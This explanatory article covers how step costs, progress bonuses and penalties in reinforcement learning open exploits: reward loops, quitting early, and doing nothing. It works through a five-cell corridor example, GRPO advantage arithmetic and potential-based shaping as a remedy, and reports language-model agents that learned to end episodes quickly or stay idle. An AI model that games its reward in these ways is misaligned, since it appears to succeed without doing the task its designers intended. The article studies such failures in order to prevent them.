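# Step Costs, Bonuses and Penalties in Reinforcement Learning: How Repeated Actions Exploit Them and Which Fixes Work

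## What step costs, bonuses and penalties are for

In reinforcement learning, a program such as a game player, robot controller or large language model learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The simplest reward rule gives 1 for a finished task and 0 for everything else. Learning from such a rule is often slow and sometimes fails altogether, so designers add smaller amounts, such as a deduction for each step (a step cost), a bonus for getting part of the way or a penalty for a harmful move. These additions can speed up learning a great deal, but they can also change which behaviour gets the most reward. For example, a program may get more reward by collecting one small bonus over and over than by finishing the task.

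The learner, called the agent, observes the state of its environment at each step and picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, usually with some randomness. An episode is one run of the task, which ends at an ending state or the time limit, and the return is the sum of the rewards over that episode. Many designers make later rewards count for less by multiplying each reward by a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, once for every step of delay. The return is then r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives on the fourth step adds 7.29 to the return.

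The same vocabulary fits language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a 2026 survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues, defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far, the action as the next token (a word or piece of a word), the policy as the model itself, and an episode as one complete response. The survey reports that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ to 1, which means no discounting.

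### A corridor with five cells

The running example is a small corridor with cells numbered 0 to 4. The agent starts in cell 0, and each action moves it one cell left or right. The exit is cell 4, and a pit lies to the left of cell 0. An episode lasts at most 100 steps, and rewards are not discounted.

| Event | Reward | Ends the episode? |
|---|---|---|
| Any step | −0.1 | No |
| Entering cell 2 | +1, every time | No |
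| Reaching the exit | +10 | Yes |
| Falling into the pit | −1 | Yes |

The amounts add up, so a step into cell 2 gives a reward of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The designer intends the agent to take four steps to the right, with rewards of −0.1, 0.9, −0.1 and 9.9, for a return of 10.6.

### How training makes better-paid behaviour more likely

An untrained agent in the corridor wanders at first. Training uses the record of that wandering to raise the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected and lower the probability of actions that led to less. An action's advantage is the difference between the reward that followed it and the reward the agent could expect from that state. In the methods now standard for language models, the sign of the advantage determines whether an update makes the action more or less likely, and its size determines how strong the update is. The reward is the only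 part of this calculation that reflects what the designer wants.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, the older of the two methods that matter most here. PPO trains a value function alongside the policy. This function, usually a second neural network, predicts the return from each state and so supplies the "expected" part of the advantage. PPO also limits how much one batch of experience can change the policy. For each action, it computes the ratio of the new probability to the old one and removes any incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band, for instance 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that random behaviour scored 0 and the best result scored 1, the version with that band averaged 0.82 and a version without any limit averaged −0.39.

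A language model's value function takes a lot of memory and compute because it is typically about as large as the model itself. It is also hard to train when only the last token of a response receives a reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) therefore introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which doesn't use a value function. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question (64 in that work) and scores each one. It calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. In the basic version, every token of an answer receives the same advantage.

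Suppose a model attempts a problem four times and only the first attempt succeeds, giving rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the sample standard deviation is 0.5, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of +1.5 and each failure gets −0.5. The update makes answers like the first slightly more likely and answers like the other three slightly less likely.

### Why a reward at the end is hard to learn from

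If all four attempts fail, every reward is 0 and so is the average, which makes every advantage 0. The model then learns nothing from the computation used on that problem. It also learns nothing when all four succeed, but in that case there is less left to learn.

If a model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G attempts contains both a success and a failure with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. *ThinkPrior* (2026) proves that the expected size of the training signal is proportional to this probability, which is highest when the model succeeds half the time. In groups of eight, about 99% of groups carry a signal when p = 0.5, but only about 8% do when p = 0.01. The model therefore learns little from hard problems, which can make up a large share of the training set. On the hard problems in *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), a model trained with ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% within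 16 tries.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that the share of problems on which every attempt failed correlated strongly with poor performance across training checkpoints (r = −0.86). Some of that correlation must be circular, because a weaker model fails every attempt on more problems, whatever the cause of its weakness. But the algebra doesn't depend on the correlation. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) calls exploration on hard tasks the central problem for agents that act over many turns, since a group of failures contains no success to reinforce.

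Even when an agent succeeds, a single reward at the end doesn't distinguish the good steps from the bad. Suppose an agent in a much longer corridor reaches the exit after 300 steps, 100 of them in the wrong direction. The basic form of GRPO reinforces all 300 equally, and the effect of the wrong steps averages out only over many episodes.

Animal trainers faced the problem of rare rewards long before programmers did. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, a lecture at Brown University, gives the example of teaching a dog to fetch slippers. A trainer who waits for the complete performance may never get to reward the dog. So the trainer rewards it for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them. Psychologists call this shaping. In reinforcement learning, a shaping reward is any reward added to the task's own to guide learning. The dog's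 trainer changes what earns a reward as the dog improves, whereas a designer of training environments often sets the rewards in advance and keeps them fixed for millions of steps.

When every attempt in a group fails, shaping rewards can still provide a learning signal, and in GRPO that signal can be surprisingly strong. If all four attempts fail but one earns a bonus of 0.1, the average reward is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.05. The attempt with the bonus then gets an advantage of (0.1 − 0.025) / 0.05 = +1.5, the same as a full success earned in the earlier group. When the bonus is the only reward that varies, dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of its size. Versions of GRPO that skip the division, as *Max Out GRPO Signal* does, give a small bonus a proportionally small advantage.

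### What each addition is meant to do

Designers still use step costs, bonuses and penalties together. *GLST* (2026) describes a navigation agent that receives a bonus for reaching its goal, a reward for progress towards it, a penalty for collisions and a constant penalty per step. The step penalty is meant to encourage efficient movement and discourage idling and detours.

The completion bonus, such as the 10 for reaching the exit in the corridor, defines the task. It is needed whenever an episode can end in more than one way, because otherwise the reward doesn't identify the good ending. A wrong-action penalty discourages something the designer wants the agent to avoid along the way, such as a collision. Small penalties sometimes also help the agent explore. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) compared two language-model agents trained with PPO under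 identical settings, except that one also received a penalty weighted at one fortieth of the success reward. That agent explored more widely, and its gain in success appeared after the first 50 training steps.

A progress bonus, like the 1 for entering cell 2, gives the agent a reward it can find before it finds the exit. Its size and placement need care. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) tested several schemes on a chain of 60 states with the goal at the far end. When they marked every third state as a subgoal, with a reward of −0.7 instead of −1 for entering it, their agent learned more slowly than it did with no subgoals. Rewards that rose towards the goal worked much better than constant ones. When an optimisation program chose a separate reward for each state, all the intermediate rewards were negative, which keeps stopping along the way from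 being more attractive than reaching the goal.

A step cost is meant to make an agent finish quickly and to encourage exploration. If the only reward is at the exit and future rewards aren't discounted, an agent that takes 4 steps earns the same return as one that takes 90, so training doesn't favour the shorter route. A cost of 0.1 per step makes the shorter route's return 8.6 higher. A discount factor below 1 would also favour the shorter route, so a step cost isn't needed just to encourage speed. The evidence that a step cost helps exploration is a theorem.

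### Koenig and Simmons on the cost of a step

In 1991, Steven Whitehead showed that the number of steps a simple reinforcement learner with no prior knowledge takes before it first reaches a goal can be exponential in the number of states. Koenig and Simmons (1993) proved in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* that a small change in how the designer sets up the task removes the problem.

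Q-learning keeps a table that estimates, for every pair of state and action, the return that will follow. In each state the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. It then replaces that estimate with the reward it receives plus the highest estimate in the next state, which the designer may choose to discount. Suppose the table starts at zero and the agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal. Until it gets there, every update replaces a zero with a zero. The table doesn't record what the agent has tried, so its choices amount to a random walk, as Koenig (1997) explains in his thesis *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*.

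A random walk is tolerable in a plain corridor, because a wrong step sets the agent back only one step. It becomes impractical when a mistake erases much more progress. In a chain of 20 cells, for example, where one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start, a random walker must choose "forward" 20 times in a row, which takes about two million steps on average.

Suppose instead that every action gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal adds nothing. An agent in cell 2 of a corridor steps left, and the entry for "left in cell 2" drops from 0 to −1. In cell 1 it steps right, and that entry drops to −1 too. Back in cell 2, it compares −1 for left with 0 for right and goes right. Trying an action lowers its entry below those of untried actions, so the agent turns to those next. In the worst case, the number of steps to the goal grows with the cube of the number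 of states. For 20 states, that is 8,000 steps, up to a constant factor. Koenig and Simmons also showed in *Exploration with and without a Map* that no search method that starts without knowledge of its surroundings has a better worst-case rate of growth.

The result covers only the search up to the first arrival at the goal, in environments where each action always has the same effect. Koenig left the extension to environments with random outcomes for future work. He also proved the same cubic bound without a step cost, for an agent whose table starts at 1, the value of the goal itself. Both approaches work because they make untried actions look better than tried ones.

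Experiments in small environments are consistent with the theorem. Sowerby and colleagues found that a penalty per step led to faster learning on their 60-state chain than a reward at the goal. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) reports a similar effect in an enlarged version of MountainCar, a standard test in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley. With a penalty of 1 per step, finding the goal was no longer the bottleneck.

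The theorem does not apply directly to language models. Q-learning updates its table after every step, whereas basic GRPO compares the total rewards of whole attempts. If every attempt in the corridor runs to the limit of 100 steps, each has the same total step cost of 10, so the step cost by itself still gives GRPO no learning signal.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is when an agent earns high reward under the written reward function but fails to do what the designer wanted. The term doesn't imply malice or malfunction, because training always makes higher-reward behaviour more likely. Yang and colleagues argue that shaping and reward hacking are linked, because each added term gives a policy something else to exploit, and that a sparse reward is harder to hack because it gives a policy less to exploit. Three exploits recur with step costs, bonuses and penalties. In a reward loop, the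 agent repeats a sequence of actions that returns it to its starting point with a net gain in reward. In an early exit, the agent ends the episode by failing because continuing would lose it more reward. In inaction, the agent does nothing useful because every useful action risks a penalty. The agents in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) did this by staying on safe cells until time ran out.

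## When looping, quitting or doing nothing pays better than finishing

A designer can calculate from the reward function when each of these three exploits will earn a higher return than finishing. In the loop, an agent in the corridor steps back and forth between cells 1 and 2 and collects the bonus of 1 each time it enters cell 2. Each round trip takes two steps and adds 0.8 to the return, which is the bonus minus 0.2 in step costs. Over 100 steps the agent collects fifty bonuses and accumulates 10 in step costs, so its return is 40, compared with 10.6 for the direct route to the exit.

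### When a loop makes a profit

Suppose a cycle takes k steps, each step costs c, and the agent collects a bonus b once per cycle. The cycle makes a profit when

b > kc.

Any penalty inside the cycle reduces the net reward from each loop. A designer who notices the loop in the corridor might penalize the agent 0.3 for every step to the left. Each round trip contains one such step, so its net reward falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Looping for the whole episode then returns 25.3, still more than twice the return from the direct route. The penalty would have to reach 0.8 to reduce the net reward from a round trip to zero.

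Changing either of the other two numbers also works. This loop loses reward overall if the bonus is below 0.2 or the step cost is above 0.5, although a step cost that high also encourages the agent to quit. In a larger environment, k is hard to know because the designer has to find the shortest way back to every bonus. If the agent finds a shorter one, it can gain reward from a loop that the designer calculated would lose it.

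### Looping first and finishing at the end

The agent can both loop and exit. It can loop until step 98, when it enters cell 2 for the 49th time, and use the last two steps to reach the exit. It collects 49 from the checkpoint and 10 from the exit and loses 10 to step costs, for a return of 49, the highest any policy can achieve in the corridor.

This agent succeeds in every episode, so a designer who tracks only the success rate will miss the loop. The designer can detect it from episode length and return, because the agent takes 100 steps on a four-step task and its return is far above the 10.6 that the intended route can earn.

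A shorter time limit helps only partly. With a limit of 20 steps, looping for the whole episode returns 8, less than the direct route, but looping first and then finishing still returns 17.

To time its finish, the agent needs to know how many steps remain. In *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig explain that when there is a fixed deadline, the best action in a state can depend on the time left. An agent with three steps left may have to take a risky shortcut that it could avoid with 100 steps left.

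*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that when the agent doesn't know how much time remains, it can't distinguish states that differ only in the time remaining, and the time limit looks like a random chance that the episode will end. If such an agent always takes the same action in the same cell, it can't loop first and finish later. It can either loop for the whole episode and earn 40, or go straight to the exit and earn the completion bonus plus 0.6. Going to the exit is better if the bonus is above 39.4.

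Random action selection weakens that protection. Suppose the completion bonus is 100 and, each time the agent is in cell 2, it heads for the exit with probability 0.1 and otherwise steps back. Its average return is 107.2, compared with 100.6 for the direct route. The agent occasionally runs out of time, but the extra checkpoint bonuses outweigh that loss.

Language models can often work out how much time remains. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* points out that knowing the elapsed time is enough if the limit never varies. A language model's state includes all the text so far, so a model with a fixed turn limit can in principle count the turns it has used.

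### How large the completion bonus must be

Raising the completion bonus never stops the looping when rewards are undiscounted and the agent knows the time limit. If the bonus is B, the direct route returns B + 0.6, while looping first and finishing on the last step returns B + 39. The difference is 38.4 whatever the value of B, because the agent collects the bonus either way.

Discounting changes the result because it makes a delayed bonus worth less. Suppose γ = 0.99 and there is no time limit. An agent in cell 2 can head for the exit now or make one more round trip first. The round trip earns −0.1 + 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.791. It also delays the finish by two steps, which multiplies the value of finishing, F, by 0.99² = 0.9801. Finishing now is better when

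F > 0.791 + 0.9801F,

which means that F must exceed about 39.7. The exit is two steps away, so F = 0.99B − 0.199, and the completion bonus has to be greater than about 40.

The loop earns an average of 0.4 per step, so the bonus needed to stop it is close to 0.4/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, a bonus of 4.4 is enough, so the corridor's existing bonus of 10 would work. At γ = 0.999, the bonus would have to exceed 400.

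A designer who doesn't know what loops an environment contains can set a more cautious completion bonus. Russell and Norvig give the standard bound, which is that if no reward is larger than Rmax, an endless sequence of discounted rewards can't add up to more than Rmax/(1 − γ). The largest reward in the corridor, apart from the one for the exit, is 0.9, so the bound is 90. A completion bonus slightly above 90 would be worth more than any loop.

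Lowering γ also shrinks the value of a distant exit. At γ = 0.9, a bonus of 10 for an exit 50 steps away is worth less than 0.06 at the start, so the agent has almost no reason to go there. Raising γ to 1, the usual setting for language models, removes that problem but also removes the bound. For those models, a larger completion bonus won't discourage a loop that earns net reward and leaves time to finish.

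### When quitting beats trying

An agent can sometimes get a higher return by ending the episode early. Suppose the designer replaces the corridor with a maze that has the same step cost, exit and pit, but no checkpoint. An agent that searches for 100 steps without finding the exit has a return of −10. An agent that walks straight into the pit has a return of −1.1, from one step cost and the penalty of 1.

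If successful searches take 50 steps, each one returns 10 − 5 = 5. With a success probability of p, searching returns 5p − 10(1 − p) on average. That is better than −1.1 only if p is above 8.9/15, or about 0.59. In general, if a success returns S, a failed search costs L and quitting costs E, searching is worthwhile when

p > (L − E)/(L + S).

On a hard task, an untrained agent's chance of finding the exit is likely to be well below 0.59, so quitting gives the highest expected return at the start of training. The agent can then get stuck quitting, because if it always walks into the pit, it gains no more experience of the maze and its chance of finding the exit doesn't improve.

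GRPO can strongly reinforce quitting. Suppose three of the four attempts in a group search for 100 steps and fail, while the fourth falls into the pit. The rewards are −10, −10, −10 and −1.1, so the fourth attempt gets an advantage of +1.5, the same as a lone success would get. Language models trained in small game environments have learned to die quickly.

By this formula, raising the completion bonus from 10 to 100 lowers the threshold from 0.59 to about 0.085. Cutting the step cost to 0.01 removes the threshold, because a failed search then costs 1, less than the 1.01 for the pit. A designer can therefore keep the agent from choosing the pit by keeping the total step cost of a full episode below the cost of failing on purpose.

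A step cost high enough to stop looping can make quitting better than finishing. At 0.5 per step, the lowest cost at which the loop between cells 1 and 2 yields no net reward, a search that is certain to succeed after 50 steps returns −15. Walking into the pit returns −1.5, so the agent should quit even if it knows the search would succeed.

### Russell and Norvig's grid

A grid in Russell and Norvig's chapter is the best-known illustration of how a step reward changes behaviour. It has four columns and three rows, with a wall in one square. The agent starts in the bottom left corner. An exit in the top right corner gives a reward of +1, and an exit just below it gives −1. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. An agent that hits a wall stays where it is.

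Every square other than the exits gives the same reward. *Making Complex Decisions* gives the best policy for several values of that reward, without discounting:

| Reward per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Head for the nearest exit, even if it pays −1 |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to the +1 exit and risk slipping into the −1 exit |
| −0.04 | Take the longer, safer way round to the +1 exit |
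| −0.0221 to 0 | Take no risk of slipping into the −1 exit, however long that takes |
| Above 0 | Avoid both exits for ever |

Other policies are best between these ranges. In the lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, Gao (2021) draws the policies square by square, and two are worth following in detail.

When the reward per step is below −1.6284, the agent heads from the start towards the −1 exit, which is four moves away, instead of the +1 exit, which is five. If moves never slipped, the −1 exit would be the better choice only at a step cost above 2, because the +1 exit takes one more move and gives a reward 2 higher. With slips, the threshold for the whole grid is a step cost of 1.6284. This is a clear case of an early exit, because the agent can reach the +1 exit and knows where it is.

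When the reward per step is between −0.0221 and 0, the step penalty is so small that the agent will take any number of steps to avoid the −1 exit. In the square to the left of that exit, it pushes left against the wall, which looks like a fault. Four times out of five it stays where it is, and otherwise it slips up or down to safety. It needs five attempts on average, for a total reward of −0.1 if each step gives −0.02. Each attempt to move up instead would have a one in ten chance of slipping into the −1 exit.

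Without discounting, any positive reward per step makes the agent stay forever, because its total reward has no limit. With discounting, the size of the reward matters. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 0.01 per step adds up to 1 over an endless episode, the same as the reward for the good exit. A designer who gives a walking robot a small reward for each time step it stays upright should therefore compare that total with the reward for finishing.

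### Why the sign of the reward matters

Two studies isolate the same effect in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's behaviour instead of a designer-written reward. One common method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a second network to score how closely the agent's behaviour resembles the expert's, then converts that score into a reward. Depending on the conversion formula, the rewards can be always positive, always negative or a mixture.

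*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compared these formulas in several small environments. With positive rewards, GAIL did not learn the task in any environment, and its episodes always ran to the time limit. Negative rewards worked well in two environments where completing the task was the only way to end the episode. Where there were several ways to end it, negative rewards led to shorter episodes and a lower success rate than neutral ones, because the agents learned to end the episode without completing the task.

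*DERAIL* (2020), a collection of diagnostic tests, includes a test of this problem with only three states. The agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third and end the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version of the test and −1 in the other, so the agent should keep alternating in the +1 version and end the episode as soon as possible in the −1 version. Many implementations of imitation learning fail one of the two versions because they wrongly assign a value of zero to ending states. They can still appear to work well because this bias happens to favor the correct behavior on many tasks.

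In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a version of this result for ideal agents. They studied AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that can learn any computable environment, and AIμ, a related model that knows its environment from the start. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but it is simple enough to prove theorems about.

In these models, the probabilities of the agent's next observation can add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.9, Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the chance that the agent dies, after which it observes nothing and takes no more actions. They prove that a reward-maximising agent behaves as if death were a state that it can never leave and that always gives a reward of 0. No designer has to choose this value, because it is 0 simply when there are no later rewards to add up.

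Whether AIμ avoids death depends on the sign of the other rewards. If they are all zero or more, it avoids certain death as long as some other action has a positive value. If they are all negative, it takes a fatal action whenever one is available. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore turns an agent that avoids death into one that seeks it.

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change how policies rank if they all collect it the same number of times. But a policy that ends the episode sooner collects it less often, so subtracting a constant favours short episodes and adding one favours long episodes.

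*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an environment in which subtracting a constant from every reward changes which action is better. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1 per step. Action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a one in two chance of ending everything each time. Successive rewards are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3, so the safe action is better. If 3 is subtracted from every reward, action 1 gives −2 per step and is worth −2, while action 2 gives −1 and is worth −1/3. The dangerous action is now better, although its reward is still exactly 1 more than the safe action's.

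Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safety device. An agent that prefers to stop existing would shut itself down once it was capable enough to do so, instead of improving itself further. They call the proposal tentative. They warn that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous, and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself would be a considerable design problem.

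Wyeth and Hutter dispute the interpretation behind the theorem, in which the missing probability is a chance of death. They know of no strong argument for this interpretation and argue that the missing probability can just as naturally represent ignorance about what comes next. Their objection matters for AIXI but much less for ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent receives no further reward after an episode ends.

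Ordinary agents also differ from AIXI in how they learn about endings. AIXI never observes its own death, so each danger it survives makes it more confident that its environment is safe. An ordinary agent restarts after every ending and learns from thousands of them. If ending early earns more reward than finishing the task, the agent has many chances to discover this.

### When doing nothing is best

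A reward function that contains only penalties makes inaction an optimal policy. Suppose an agent gets −1 for each wrong action and 0 for everything else. The highest possible return is 0, and an agent that does nothing always gets it. An agent that attempts a task of 50 actions and makes a mistake on 1% of them has an average return of −0.5. Even finishing without a mistake only matches the idle agent's return, so the agent has no incentive to finish.

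A reward for success gives the agent a reason to try, but only if it is likely enough to succeed. Suppose success pays R, a failed attempt costs a penalty w, and doing nothing pays 0. Trying is worthwhile when the probability of success is greater than

w/(R + w).

If success earns 1 and quitting earns 0, an agent penalized 0.25 for failing does better to quit when its chance of success is below 20%. A penalty of 1 raises that threshold to 50%, and a penalty of 4 raises it to 80%. Exams that deduct marks for wrong answers discourage guessing in the same way. But a student who leaves a question blank can still study later, while an agent has to attempt the task to get better at it.

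A success reward has no effect on a group of attempts that contains no success. Suppose all four attempts in a GRPO group fail. Three incur a penalty of 0.1, and the fourth does nothing. The rewards are −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and 0, so the idle attempt gets an advantage of +1.5. Even a tiny penalty can therefore train a model to do nothing on problems it can't yet solve, and agents have become inactive under penalties in experiments.

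A step cost discourages waiting, but what the agent does instead depends on which endings are available. If the corridor keeps its step cost and pit but loses both bonuses, wandering until time runs out loses 10, entering the pit loses 1.1, and reaching the exit four steps away loses only 0.4. The agent should go to the exit even though it gives no reward. This is the scheme behind Koenig and Simmons's result. But if the exit were more than 11 steps away, entering the pit would lose less than reaching the exit, so the step cost would give the agent an incentive to quit.

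### Rewarding a means as if it were the end

The loop in the corridor is attractive partly because the return covers only one episode. The direct route earns 10.6 in four steps, or 2.65 per step, while the loop earns 0.4 per step. If the agent went back to the start after each exit and training maximised average reward per step, finishing as often as possible would be better than looping.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that this remedy fails when the agent can't return to the goal quickly. The paper's environment has three states: an ordinary state with reward 0 that is slow to leave, an intermediate state with reward −1 where the agent can stay indefinitely, and a goal with a large reward M. After reaching the goal, the agent goes back to the ordinary state.

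Suppose M = 100 and leaving the first state takes 100 steps on average. A full cycle then takes 102 steps and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best the agent can do. Now suppose the designer tries to encourage progress by changing the reward in the intermediate state from −1 to M/20 = 5. A full cycle now earns 105 in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step, so the agent stays there forever. It earns −1 per step under the original rewards, which is the worst possible result.

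With these numbers, any bonus above 0.99, just under 1% of the reward for the goal, has the same effect as a bonus of 5. The longer the agent needs to return to the goal, the smaller the bonus, as a share of M, that is enough to cause harm.

Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result for this environment, using reward functions that mix a state's true reward with its value, meaning the future reward an agent in that state can expect. An intermediate state has a high value because it leads to the goal, so any such mixture rewards the agent for being there. However small the share of value, the best policy under the mixture earns −1 per step if M is large enough and the first state is slow enough to leave.

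They identify two features that make an environment vulnerable: the agent can't visit the highly rewarding states often, and it can easily revisit a low-reward state that leads to them. The corridor has both, because an agent can reach the exit once per episode but can enter cell 2 fifty times.

A progress bonus like this can arise without anyone writing one. Many systems learn their reward function from people's choices between short recordings of behaviour. If people prefer a recording because of where it seems to be heading, the learned function will reward the promising position itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the standard learning method recovers the value of each state instead of its reward. In their three-state environment, M then needs to be only slightly more than 1 for the agent to get stuck.

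In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely because it kept receiving reward there. A hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder could have a similar incentive to stall. Treatment starts with short periods in which the patient resists a compulsion and builds up to longer ones. A system that gets a reward for each short period, and loses its patient once treatment succeeds, would collect the most reward by never moving on to longer periods.

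Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto warned in their 1998 textbook that an agent rewarded for subgoals might find a way to achieve them without achieving the real goal. The theorem also shows that a small bonus isn't necessarily safe. However, it covers only the three-state environment, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of a mixture to be too strict for real reward functions. The *Montezuma's Revenge* case suggests that the mechanism operates outside that definition, but it doesn't show how often.

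### Why a simplified reward is almost never safe

In all these exploits, one policy scores higher on the written reward, but the designer prefers another. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines two reward functions as hackable if they disagree in this way, ranking some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. In the corridor, endless looping scores 40 under the written reward and the direct route scores 10.6. A reward given only for reaching the exit would rank the direct route higher.

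"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" uses the example of a cleaning robot to show that a small change to a reward can make it hackable. The owner of a house wants the attic, bedroom and kitchen cleaned and values each equally, so the true reward is 1 per room. A simpler reward that pays 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. It misses some differences between policies but never ranks two policies in the opposite order from the true reward. A reward that pays only for the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

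A small change in what the owner wants can also make a reward hackable. Suppose the robot gets 1 point for each room it cleans, while cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner. The simplified reward is still unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the reward becomes hackable, because the robot earns more for cleaning the attic and bedroom (2 points) than for cleaning the kitchen (1 point), even though the owner values the kitchen more (3 versus 2.5).

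In that example the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but most trained policies choose actions with some randomness. Skalse and colleagues prove a much stricter result for the set of all such policies. Two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return, which makes that one useless for training.

The proof uses the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum of the rewards for each action in each state, where the weights are how often the policy takes that action there, with later visits discounted. Each policy is a point in a space whose coordinates are these visit counts, and a reward function defines the direction in which the return rises fastest. If two reward functions define different directions, some small change in these counts raises one return and lowers the other. When action probabilities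 can vary freely, some policy always produces this change.

The theorem also holds if the set includes only policies whose return is within some fixed distance of the best, however small that distance is. Excluding bad policies because training is unlikely to end with one therefore doesn't avoid the result. The theorem also holds for almost deterministic policies.

The result is different if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues state that any reward function then forms an unhackable pair with some second one that neither gives every policy the same return nor ranks the policies in the same order as the first. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this statement by adding the condition that the visit counts of the listed policies must not all lie on a single line. If they do, any two reward functions that distinguish between the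 policies rank them either in the same order or in reverse order, so no such second reward function exists. The paper derives the result for randomised policies from a broader theorem that also covers agents planning with an inaccurate model of their environment.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. Two reward functions are hackable if they rank just one pair of policies in opposite orders, even if the difference is tiny or training would never find those policies. Their example is a dishwashing robot whose reward does not rank solving climate change above washing dishes. That makes the reward hackable, but the robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. A hackable reward can therefore work well in practice, and the theorem does not give the probability that it will fail.

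Under the theorem, keeping step costs, bonuses and penalties small or roughly in line with the task does not guarantee that they are safe. If the reward still distinguishes between policies after such an addition, the addition is safe across all policies only if it leaves their ranking unchanged.

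## Paying only for changes in a state's score

Potential-based shaping gives every state a score, called its potential, and replaces the fixed bonus for reaching a state with the change in score when the agent moves. A step to a higher-scoring state earns reward and a step back loses it, so moving in a circle earns nothing. This form of shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged in any environment. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced the method in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* and traced known failures, such as a simulated cyclist that rode in circles and a soccer robot that vibrated beside the ball, to shaping rewards that lacked this form.

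If Φ(s) is the potential of state s, the shaping reward for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose the designer of the corridor removes the bonus of 1 for entering cell 2 and instead gives cells 2 and 3 a potential of 1 and everything else a potential of 0. With γ = 0.99, the shaping rewards are:

| Move | Shaping reward |
|---|---|
| Cell 1 to cell 2 | 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99 |
| Cell 2 back to cell 1 | 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1 |
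| Cell 2 to cell 3 | 0.99 × 1 − 1 = −0.01 |
| Cell 3 to the exit | 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1 |

An agent that steps from cell 1 to cell 2 and back gains 0.99 and then loses 1. The loss comes one step later, so discounting reduces it to 0.99 and the two cancel exactly. Only the step costs are left, so every round trip now lowers the return.

The loss of 1 at the exit cancels what the agent gained on entering cell 2. The exit also gives 10, so the agent still earns 8.9 for finishing, after this loss and the step cost of 0.1.

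### Why the ranking of policies stays the same

Let an agent pass through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) is added once and subtracted once, and so is the term for every later state. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, a condition that *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) states explicitly, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows. The shaping then only subtracts Φ(s₀) from the return.

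The agent's actions can't change where it started, so every policy loses the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. This meets the strict condition of Skalse and colleagues.

The original proof works with the value of single actions. Klassen (2016) sets it out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the paper. The optimal value of an action, Q*(s, a), equals the average of its immediate reward plus γ times the best value available in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and rearranging gives the same equation for Q*(s, a) − Φ(s), with the shaped reward in place of the original, so the shaped task's optimal values are the original ones minus Φ(s). Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the best action stays the same. Klassen adds that the identity holds for any policy, so near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, which matters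 because training rarely finds the exact optimum.

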